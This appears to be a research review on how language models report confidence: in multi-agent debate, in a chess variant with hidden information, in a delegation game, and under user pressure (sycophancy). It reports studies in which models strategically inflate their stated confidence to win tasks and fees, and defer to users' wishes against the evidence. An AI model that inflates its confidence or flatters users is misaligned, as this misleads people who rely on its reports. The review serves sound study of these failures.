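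Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* why it could help agents to see each other's confidence. They build on a simple model of debate in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's tally for each time that answer was given.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a tally of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it believes the right answer with 60% probability. On average, three of the five will then give the right answer and two the wrong one. Adding these answers brings each agent's tally to six and four, which is still 60%. The larger tally makes each agent's belief firmer, but talking hasn't made the agents more accurate.

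Now let each answer count in proportion to the confidence attached to it:

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | New tallies | Belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.7 and 3.0 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 and 3.2 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.7 and 3.8 | 60% |

If agents report higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, the group drifts towards the truth. Raising every number by 0.1 hardly matters, but reporting 0.9 for every answer removes the benefit, because the group can no longer use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. A group of agents can tolerate general overstatement as long as the answers keep the same ranking by confidence, but a user who acts on any answer above 80% can't.

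Untrained models often report confidence near the top of the scale for nearly every answer, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to take part in these debates. The reward combined credit for correct answers with a logarithmic score on the stated confidence (0 to 10). Five copies then debated for five rounds and settled the answer by majority vote.

Ordinary debate, without confidence scores, did worse than a simple vote on the initial answers in 11 of 16 comparisons of model and benchmark. To isolate the effect of confidence, the researchers also trained versions to pick the best answer from the group with no reward for calibration. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the one with confidence scores was more accurate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.1 to 5.2 points, though some benchmarks overlap. Part of this gain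 may come from the training itself rather than from agents reading each other's scores, because the researchers didn't test a version in which the scores were calibrated but hidden.

The agents in this study could afford to be honest because they shared a goal and the reward paid for accuracy.

Inflating a visible confidence score helps a model only if readers respond to it, and there is some evidence that other models do. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, one of them Qwen3, debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed on an answer. Both tended to be persuaded more by arguments with higher confidence scores. The researchers could not tell whether those arguments were better or whether the models were reacting to the score itself. Attaching different scores to the same argument would show whether the score itself has an effect.

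Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%. When the two disagreed, a model that switched to its opponent's answer was often more confident in it than it had been in its own, and a model that kept its answer lost no confidence. Disagreement therefore tended to make the pair more confident, regardless of which model was right. Still, the debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

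Models also seem to revise their confidence less than people do in the same conversation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), each human judge deliberated with two language models on a debate all three had followed. From before the debate to after the deliberation, average human confidence rose from 65.9 to 78.5 among judges who began from well-founded assumptions and from 60.5 to 73.2 among those who began from mistaken ones. Accuracy rose along with confidence in both groups.

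The models' confidence stayed high and flat during the deliberation, even though their accuracy fell as they switched to the wrong answer more often than to the right one. Reported confidence that doesn't change when a model changes its answer is poor evidence of what the model believes, and it doesn't look like a tactic adapted to the other participants either.

How useful token probabilities are for measuring what an agent believes during a debate depends on the agent's role. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) paired a "Constructor" with an "Auditor" and had another model grade the reasoning of both. When the agents scored work against a rubric, low token probabilities identified serious failures of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.80 for the Constructor but only 0.63 for the Auditor. Experimenters checking that an agent's belief stays fixed when an opponent can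 see its reported confidence should therefore compare debaters in the same role.

### Overconfidence with nobody to bluff

In a game with hidden information, a model benefits from having accurate beliefs, but its opponent cannot see them. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested models on such a game, a chess variant that Joshi had designed before the study. A player wins by capturing the opponent's piece that holds royal status. The king holds this status at first, but from the fourth turn a player can transfer it to another piece without the opponent being told, and can do so again 15 moves after each transfer.

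On every turn, the model chose a move and listed the opposing pieces most likely to hold royal status, with a probability for each. The software logged the transfers, so Joshi could check each probability against the truth after the game. The opponent was a simple chess program that followed fixed rules and took no account of the model's beliefs.

The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Joshi looked at captures of pieces to which the model had just given at least a 50% chance of being royal. In the original set of games, none of 22 such captures was correct. In a repeat, one of 40 was. Four other set-ups did better, though on few captures:

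| Model | Correct captures at high confidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a larger limit on output length | 4 of 10 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50.0% |

When the table's rows are compared in pairs, only the difference between the top and bottom rows is clearly larger than chance could explain. The figures don't show that stronger models are better calibrated in this game, and Joshi doesn't claim this.

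The main model's poor record comes partly from how the sample was formed. Pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the royal one, so captures are hard cases. The task may also have been close to impossible. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, no method Joshi tried against this opponent reliably beat an even guess over the surviving pieces, not even a hand-built tracker with full access to the state of the game.

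Neither point justifies the probabilities the model stated. A player who can't know where the royal piece is should spread its probability thinly over many pieces, as an even guess does. At the moment of capture, the even guess had a Brier score of 0.020, against 0.145 for the model. The model claimed knowledge it didn't have. This was a failure of self-assessment and can't have been a bluff aimed at the opponent, because the opponent never used the number.

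This result may only show that the model is badly calibrated, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also came last in ConfidenceBench. Joshi replies that general overconfidence would show up everywhere, whereas about 99% of the gap between the model's Brier score and that of the even guess came from the high-confidence captures. This reply is weak because squaring errors gives large ones much more weight. A piece wrongly rated at 90% adds 0.81 to the total, while one wrongly rated at 10% adds 0.01, so any model with a handful of very confident mistakes would produce a similar figure. The model's probabilities were also worse than the even guess across all turns from the point where transfers became possible, not only at captures.

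The model's probabilities may also have reflected the move it had committed to. It gave both in the same response, so it might have rated a piece as probably royal because it was about to capture it. Joshi grants that asking for both together may let one influence the other. But the model did not consistently match its probabilities to its move. On turns when it had named at least two candidates, 67 of its 91 captures were of pieces it had not named. In one game it put 70% and 20% on two pieces, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal.

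In both the chess results and the private debates, models overstate their chances even when the opponent can't see or use what they report. Public overconfidence is therefore evidence of bluffing only if it exceeds the private level. However, Joshi's model may still have written its probabilities as it would for a user, as it may on any benchmark.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of public and private confidence with models released in 2026, and the old result may not hold for them. Recent models are far better at long tasks that require planning against an opponent. The same improvement could make them better at estimating their chances, which would lower both their public and private confidence. Or it could make them better at seeing how the confidence they show might influence an opponent, which would widen the gap between the two.

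## Users who decide whether to rely on the model

A user can use the model's reported confidence to decide whether to give it a task or do the task herself, a choice the opponents in Prasad and Nguyen's debates did not have. If the model benefits from being chosen, it has an incentive to overstate its confidence.

Arghal and colleagues worked out mathematically what a strategic model would do in this position, then tested a language model in it.

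### The delegation game

In each round of the Confidence Game, the agent (the AI) receives a task and privately learns its chance of success, which is high if the task is easy for it and low if the task is hard. The agent then reports either "high" or "low" to the user. The user can pay a fee to delegate the task, or spend effort doing it herself, in which case she always succeeds. The agent earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She finds out whether the agent can do the task only if she delegates.

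Let r be the value of a completed task, e the user's cost of doing it and c the fee. Doing the task herself is worth r − e. Delegating is worth rp − c on average, where p is the agent's chance of success. Delegating is therefore better when

rp − c > r − e, or p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose r = 10, e = 6 and c = 2, so the threshold is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The user gets 4 from doing a task herself, 7 from delegating an easy one and 0 from delegating a hard one. She wants to delegate only the easy tasks, but the agent earns most if she delegates all of them.

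The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest. An able agent finds more of its tasks easy than a less able one. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, whereas a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees. The user starts with beliefs about the agent's ability and honesty and revises them after each round. The theory covers two rounds, and the strategic agent may care more about one than the other.

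### Why honest reporting breaks down

A user who expects every agent to report honestly takes a "high" report to mean that the task is easy, and delegates it. If the agent fails, she attributes the failure to bad luck, since agents sometimes fail at easy tasks. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report "high", collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it fails.

So honest reporting by strategic agents can't be an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds. As in cheap talk, nobody scores the report, but in the first round the agent has a reputation to protect. How much it inflates its report depends on how much a failure would damage that reputation. The table applies to agents that the user trusts enough to act on a "high" report.

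| What the user would do after delegating on a "high" report | When a strategic agent reports "high" on every hard task |
|---|---|
| Keep trusting the agent even if it failed | Always |
| Keep trusting it only if it succeeded | If this round's fee is worth more to it than the next fee times its chance of failing |
| Stop trusting it either way | If this round's fee is worth more to it than the next one |

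Suppose the user would trust the agent again only after a success. On a hard task, where the agent has a 20% chance of success and the fee is 2, reporting "high" earns it 2 now but carries an 80% chance of losing the next fee. If both rounds count equally, the expected loss is 1.6, less than the 2 it earns now, so the agent should inflate every time. If the second round counts twice as much, the expected loss is 3.2, and the agent should no longer inflate on every hard task.

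An agent in that position won't stop inflating its confidence altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. In equilibrium, it reports "high" on some hard tasks and "low" on others. Making the agent more patient changes how often the user forgives a failure, but doesn't further reduce how often the agent inflates.

Under-reporting, which here means reporting "low" on an easy task, occurs only in unusual conditions. An agent with an easy task will probably succeed, so by reporting "low" it gives up a fee and a chance to impress the user. It can gain only if the user regards a "low" report as at least as good a sign as a "high" one. An agent that expects to fail has something to gain from reporting "low", because if the user does the task herself, she never sees the failure.

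Honest agents report "high" on every easy task, so the user can sustain such a reading only if they believe that fewer than half of agents are honest. Even then, the strategic agents that under-report on easy tasks also over-report on some hard ones. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect modest reports from models that want users to choose them.

### A language model in the agent's place

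Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model its true chance of success, 85% on an easy task or 15% on a hard one, so a false report could not be an honest misjudgment. The prompt also gave the payoffs, the user's current beliefs about the agent and the weight on each round. It described the user as someone who reasons correctly from the evidence and chooses what is best for her in the current round.

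The central instruction was "Choose your signal to maximize your total weighted payoff over 2 rounds." The prompt also told the model that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", and that a strategic agent's signal "need not match its true probability".

The researchers combined 25 sets of user beliefs with four weights on the first round to make 100 states. They ran each state 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one. The model claimed high confidence on 98.3% of the easy tasks and 56.0% of the hard ones. On hard tasks, the rate was at least 50% in 75 of the 100 states and peaked at 90%.

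Some evidence suggests that the model chose its reports for their effects. Before reporting, it had to write down the payoff it expected from each report, in this round and the next. When its totals for the two reports differed, it picked the report with the higher total 95% of the time. It also inflated its reports more when the weight on the first round was high enough to make a bluff worth the risk. Mere imitation of sales talk would not explain why its reports changed with that weight.

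However, the model's response was only roughly strategic. The rate at which it inflated its confidence rose by 12 points in cases where a failure would have made the user trust the model less, and by 16 points in cases where it would not. According to the theory, the model should have inflated its confidence every time in the second group, whatever the weight.

The model inflated its confidence less than a perfectly strategic agent would have. At the highest weight on the first round, such an agent would report "high" on every hard task where the user trusted it enough to act on the report. The model did so on 72% of those tasks. Errors in its predictions of the user explain much of the gap. When the user was certain to act on a "high" report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When the model was certain to earn the next fee, it predicted earning less than half of that fee. A model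 with the same aim that predicted the user better might therefore inflate more.

Some of the inflation had little to do with persuading the user. In 36 of the 100 states, the user's opinion of the agent was so low that in equilibrium she would ignore any report. The model still claimed high confidence on about 47% of hard tasks in those states, compared with 61% in the other 64. Some of these bluffs could have worked, because a user who knew how often this model actually bluffed would have accepted "high" reports in about half of the 36 states. The rest may be bad predictions, or the model may have been acting out the word "strategic".

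The wording of the prompt mattered. In one version, which gave little more than the payoffs and beliefs, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth, and it claimed low confidence on easy tasks. The researchers reported no rates from that version. Across the other five, the model inflated its confidence on between 56% and 86% of hard tasks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The lowest rate came from the version behind the main results, in which the model had to write out its expected payoffs.

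### What inflated reports cost the user

Return to the user with a threshold of 0.6, and suppose that every agent she meets is strategic and reports as gpt-oss-120b did. If 50 of 100 tasks are easy, she will receive "high" reports on about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. About 64% of the tasks reported "high" are then easy, and the success rate on them is

0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.2 ≈ 0.65,

which is enough for her to delegate. If only 40 of the tasks are easy, she will receive "high" reports on about 39 easy tasks and 34 hard ones. The success rate falls to about 0.58, and she should do the tasks herself.

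The table shows the average value of a task to her in each case.

| | Half of tasks easy | 40% of tasks easy |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Honest agent | 5.50 | 5.20 |
| Strategic agent, and the user believes its reports | 4.35 | 3.84 |
| Strategic agent, and the user knows how it reports | 4.35 | 4.00 |

When half the tasks are easy, an honest agent would add 1.50 to the value of each task, but the strategic one adds only 0.35. Knowing how the agent reports doesn't help the user, because acting on "high" reports is still her best option. When 40% are easy, a user who believes the reports is worse off than if she had no agent. A user who knows how the agent reports can ignore it and get back to 4.00, but she can't reach 5.20, because she can no longer tell well enough from the reports which tasks are easy.

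Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation over two rounds and averaged it across their 100 states, with the mix of honest and strategic agents matching the user's beliefs. A user who took every report at face value lost 68% of the gains that honest reporting would have brought. Of that loss, 71% (about 48% of the possible gains) came from missing information, which no user can recover however well she understands the agent. A user who understood the agent well could recover the rest, about 20% of the possible gains.

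The irrecoverable share of the loss rose with the user's trust in agents, from 59% when she thought one agent in ten was honest to 95% when she thought nine in ten were.

More capable agents reduce the harm but don't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic and has low ability, a user who trusts them loses more than five times the value honest agents would have added. If every agent is strategic and capable, she loses 36% of that value. She does as well as she would with no agent when about 64% of agents are capable.

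These welfare figures were calculated for ideal users, without human participants. The researchers measured reports only for the first round and assumed that strategic agents would always claim high confidence in the second. They also assumed that a high-ability agent's rates applied to less able agents. When they tested the model as a low-ability agent in 20 of the states, its rate of inflated reports on hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower, so the main figures somewhat overstate the loss.

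### Questions the model had to judge for itself

A model normally has to estimate its own chance of being right. To test this case, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions and let it report any confidence from 0 to 1. They compared 1,088 pairs of responses on 478 questions, where each pair had one response to a plain prompt and one given inside the game.

| | Plain prompt | Inside the game |
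|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between the two | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct among answers with confidence of 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence, which rose by 3.5 points. The rest came from accuracy, which fell by 6.1 points. The researchers don't know why the model answered less well in the game. They tried a shorter game prompt, a higher output length limit, and a version without the instruction to reason about the user, and accuracy fell by about the same amount each time. The game prompt was long and complicated, which may have affected the model's confidence as well as its answers.

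The average understates how much some reports changed. When the model reported confidence below 0.6 in the plain prompt, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. Some of these increases would happen without the game, since scores selected for being low tend to be higher on a second attempt. But the reports also became coarser in the game, where 56% were exactly 1.0 and 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% in the plain prompt.

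The loss of discrimination may matter more to users than the higher average confidence, because they can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. A user who accepted any answer with at least 0.90 confidence would have been wrong about 13% of the time with the plain prompt and 26% of the time with the game prompt.

### An aim the researchers supplied

The experiment shows what a model does when someone tells it to earn fees and lets it misreport, but not that a model spontaneously inflates its confidence because a user can see it. In the main setting, the researchers supplied both the belief (the stated chance of success) and the aim. That setting doesn't isolate the effect of an audience, because the user could see the report in every condition. The comparison on the mathematics questions doesn't isolate it either, because the game prompt introduced an audience, a fee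 and a strategic role together.

Arghal and colleagues reply that nobody has to give a model such an aim deliberately. Earlier studies have found that training on human feedback can lead to manipulation, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A model that learns to seek engagement or approval could have much the same incentive as the agent in the game.

This makes the aim more plausible but doesn't show that the behaviour occurs. As with training against a reward model, the model may learn to sound confident with everyone, whereas the game specifically rewards reporting high confidence when that changes her decision. To test for that in an ordinary assistant, researchers would have to leave the fee and the strategic role out of the prompt.

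The aim could also come from whoever deploys the model. Companies write system prompts, instructions that the user normally doesn't see, and a company that earns money per task has a reason to encourage delegation. In the experiment, the trusting user lost between 68% and 85% of the possible gains depending on the prompt, with the same model throughout. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could use this to make reports less informative. In that case an assigned incentive would be realistic, although the company would be responsible.

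### Whether people act on the number

The user in the game reasons perfectly, but real users may be easier to mislead or more suspicious. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond their capabilities. Several experiments show how stated confidence can contribute to it.

The most direct study of how users decide whether to rely on a model is *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In it, 126 people identified cities from photographs, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

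| | AI's average confidence 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from using the AI, in points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Inflating the AI's stated confidence by ten points raised the rate at which people adopted its wrong advice from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The three groups reported similar levels of trust, so people seem to have mostly believed the percentages they were shown, like the trusting user in the game.

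In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and they adopted less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their results did not improve significantly.

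The participants appear to have lost trust in both the AI's answers and its confidence scores, rather than just subtracting ten points from each score. In the Confidence Game, the well-informed user recovers some of the loss because she adjusts the scores perfectly. The people in this experiment knew roughly what she knows but recovered little or nothing, so the game may underestimate the lasting harm of inflated confidence.

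Models also convey confidence through their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and judged how likely the answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

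When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, and participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in the study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are old, but the finding is about how people read explanations. It also suggests that a model could influence a user's trust by writing more or hedging less, even if its stated percentage stayed the same, and an experiment that records only those percentages would not detect this.

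In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured whether people would rely on a model before seeing its answer. Bilingual participants read a hard geography question and the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", then chose between relying on the model and looking up the answer. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the model about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

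GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the participants, who read both languages, were more willing to rely on hedged openings in Japanese. Counting hedges therefore isn't enough to judge how well they protect readers. Readers who expect hedging as a matter of style will discount it, and users who expect inflated confidence should likewise discount a model's high confidence.

Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong. They multiplied the rate of reliance by the share of such answers that were wrong, and got nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions, and people might rely less on a model for the questions it tends to get wrong. The participants also saw no answers, so they could not notice mistakes and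 become more cautious.

Experienced users who see the results can be much less trusting. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer on its own, and if it was wrong, the team lost points and the chance to answer. Players could mute the AI to prevent this, so leaving it active was a form of delegation.

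One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether players muted it, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came after the best moment, which the researchers worked out with full knowledge of the questions.

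In another part of the game, the players gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and overrelied on the AIs, giving up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion, in 1.7%. The players had good reason to be careful with the scores, because when they disagreed with an AI, its confidence was almost no help in deciding who was right.

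Several things probably explain why these players differed from the participants in the other experiments. The players were experts, they had points at stake, and they quickly found out whether an AI had been right. The Confidence Game weakens that last condition, since its user learns nothing about the tasks she keeps. With players like these, a model that inflated its confidence would risk losing future tasks after one conspicuous mistake. It would risk less on the many tasks where users can't easily check its work. The annotators who found high-commitment answers more persuasive in Asad and colleagues' study were in a similar position to those users.

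### Giving users a reason to check

Feedback and incentives can make users more careful even if the model's reports stay the same. In *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should treat the display of an AI's uncertainty as part of a repeated game with the user. In their framework, an assistant gives a recommendation and indicates how uncertain it is, and the user either accepts the recommendation or makes the effort to verify it. Her choice depends on the feedback and incentives that the interface attaches to it, and over time she settles into a policy of checking or accepting.

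Doula and colleagues tested the idea in a pilot with 180 people, giving participants feedback after every item and scoring their decisions. According to Arghal and colleagues, participants verified more often, and their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations fell by about half. Because the pilot introduced the feedback and the scoring together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

In this position paper, uncertainty is "strategic" because it shapes what the user does. The assistant chooses its signals by a fixed rule, not to influence the user. The pilot therefore provides evidence about users, and it can't show that a model reports a different confidence level when someone is reading.

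In the Confidence Game, the agent collects its fee even when it fails. A user who could check the work before paying would remove most of what the agent gains by inflating its confidence. But checking takes effort, and a user who has to verify every confident answer may save little by delegating.

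## Whether the user is an audience or a source of evidence

The user in the delegation game never said what she thought the answer was. Real users often do, and a model may then change its answer or its confidence. This change is an audience effect if the model is accommodating someone who will read the reply, but not if it is treating the user's opinion as evidence about the question.

Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with users sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They linked it to training on human feedback, which can favour responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. On this account, models agree because training rewarded them for winning approval. But a model that overestimated how much users know would also agree with them too often, even if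 no user would read its answer.

### How much a user's opinion should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model gives A an 80% chance of being right. A user then says the answer is B. If she is right about 75% of such questions, she says B 25% of the time when A is right and 75% of the time when B is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of these two figures:

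80/20 × 25/75 = 4/3,

which is a probability of about 57% for A. The table shows the model's new confidence in A for other users and other starting points.

| How often the user is right | Model starts at 80% | Model starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 75% | 57% | 97% |
| 90% | 31% | 92% |

A rational model would therefore lose confidence when a trusted user disagrees, and would switch to her answer if she was reliable enough and it was unsure to begin with.

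On questions with many options, even a user who is often wrong provides useful evidence. Suppose there are ten options, and the model gives 80% to A, 5% to B and 15% to the other eight together. The user is right half the time, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If she says B, the model's confidence in A should fall to 57% and its confidence in B should rise to 32%.

Models often depart from this ideal. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* describes a 2025 experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which models were overconfident in their first answer yet overreacted when someone contradicted it. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for separating sycophancy from rational updating. Comparing a model's updates with rational ones can show that it gives a user's opinion too much weight, but not whether it does so to please her. An experimenter can test that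 by keeping her opinion in the prompt and changing who will read the answer.

### The same claim with a different reader

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran this test on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and on the Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic benchmark, and kept only those that the models answered correctly without a hint. For each question, they picked the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most plausible. They then added a sentence in which the user endorsed that option, such as "I believe the answer is C", and measured how often the models adopted it.

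In one condition, the model was told that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, it was told that only an independent factual grader would see the answer and that the user could not respond. In both, it was told that the score depended only on factual correctness, so the experiment varied the audience while holding the stakes fixed.

The user's false claim moved answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions. Shapira and colleagues plot the difference for each model but don't state the number of questions or a confidence interval in the text, so it is hard to say how large an effect they could have missed. If a model answered 500 questions in each condition and adopted the wrong option on half of them, the 95% interval around a difference of zero would extend about six percentage points either way, though comparing answers question by question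 could narrow it.

Shapira and colleagues checked whether the models had followed the instructions about who was reading, since the result would mean little if they had ignored them. They asked the models who would receive the answer and added a second decision. In one version, a choice called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. A model that understood the instructions should choose RELAY when the user could see the response and SAFE otherwise. In other versions, SAFE was always better, to detect any model that simply chose RELAY whenever the user could see the response. They report that the models understood the audience condition and used it when it mattered for the decision.

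The models returned only an option letter and were not asked for their confidence. The instructions also gave them nothing to gain from the user's approval. The test could therefore detect a habit of agreeing with whoever is watching, but a model that flatters users only when it benefits would have answered the same way in both conditions. The private condition still had a grader, so the test compared two different readers and had no condition without one.

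Other tests in the same study varied the source of the claim instead of the reader. The models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when the user stated it as her belief. They also followed an independent source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the professor's. If these changes mainly reflected a tendency to please the user, the models should have switched to her answer.

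Models that follow users more readily also tend to follow better sources more readily. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of these cases the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so Opus 5 sometimes rejected good corrections.

Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by setting 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small open models to zero, choosing weights that supported sycophantic answers. On new questions with familiar wording, this cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the user from 57.4% to 37.5%. It also made the model less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, including when they were right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights were the same in Llama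 and 30% in Qwen2.5-7B. A control selection based on factual recall shared about 1%. Giving in to users and responding to reliable sources therefore have some of their basis in common, but the overlap is only partial, so some of the basis for giving in may be specific to users.

### Models give way more when they are unsure

Bayes' rule also predicts that a model should defer to the user more readily when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4, with ten-option questions in medicine, economics and business. They asked each question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if every answer is the same, 1 bit if the answers divide evenly between two options and 2 bits if evenly among four.

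The researchers then reduced each question's options to the right answer and three wrong ones, let the model choose, and offered it another wrong option. The table shows how often models switched, averaged over the seven models.

| Questions | Model had always given the same answer | Model's answers had varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
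| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues use too strong a label when they call switching in the first column "pure sycophancy" because the model was certain and gave way anyway. The trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues showed that a model can repeat a mistake consistently, so giving the same answer 100 times doesn't make certainty rational. The main test also used neutral wording, which asked the model to consider an alternative without saying that anyone believed it. The model therefore had no stated opinion to agree with, although a request to choose again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

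The researchers also compared this neutral wording with two others. The assertive version introduced the new option with "I believe the correct answer is", and the authoritative version attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more often as the wording became more authoritative. On the economics questions, the authoritative wording made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to switch even from answers they had given consistently. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how switching rose with uncertainty.

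An assertive user may be both a better source of evidence and a more demanding audience, so the difference in switching between neutral and assertive wording fits either explanation. The difference between assertive and authoritative wording fits the evidence explanation better, because the source is presented as more expert but not as someone who will read the answer. Guo and colleagues measured switching, not stated confidence, and did not vary who would see the final choice.

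### Experts can make a model surer of a wrong answer

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the expertise of a third party more finely. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added one line saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was a particular option. On one medical benchmark, MedQA, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of questions right without an endorsement. Wrong endorsements had these effects:

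| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | +0.13 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | +0.11 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | +0.11 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | −0.26 |

The entropy comes from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, and lower entropy means higher confidence. It is an internal measure, so the experiment doesn't show what confidence the model would have stated. The figures also average over all answers, about four-fifths of which were wrong after the physician's endorsement.

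Bayes' rule would predict the change from lower to higher confidence. In the two-option example, a model that starts 80% sure of its answer becomes less sure when a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, but becomes 92% sure of the other answer when the source is right 98% of the time. A model that trusts physicians that much should become more confident in a physician's wrong answer than it was in its own correct one. The same trust raised accuracy by 38.1 points when the physician was right.

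However, on another medical benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Thinking became less confident, with higher entropy, when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. In all these prompts, the expert only gave an opinion and nothing suggested that they would read the reply, so a tendency to please the expert can't easily explain the effect.

### Deference that evidence can't explain

Some results don't fit the view of the user as a source of evidence. In Shapira and colleagues' tests of small open models, some prompts expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B". A wish is almost no evidence about which answer is right. Llama still gave in 57.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% for ordinary opinions and doubts, and Qwen gave in 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3%, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

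An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable cut Llama's rate to 4.3% for wishes, but only to 21.8% for opinions and doubts. When the user argued for the wrong answer, the rate fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. Giving in to wishes therefore seems at least partly separate from responding to reasons. Qwen showed the same pattern less strongly. The audience test used neither model, and its prompts stated a belief rather than a wish, so it could have missed deference to wishes.

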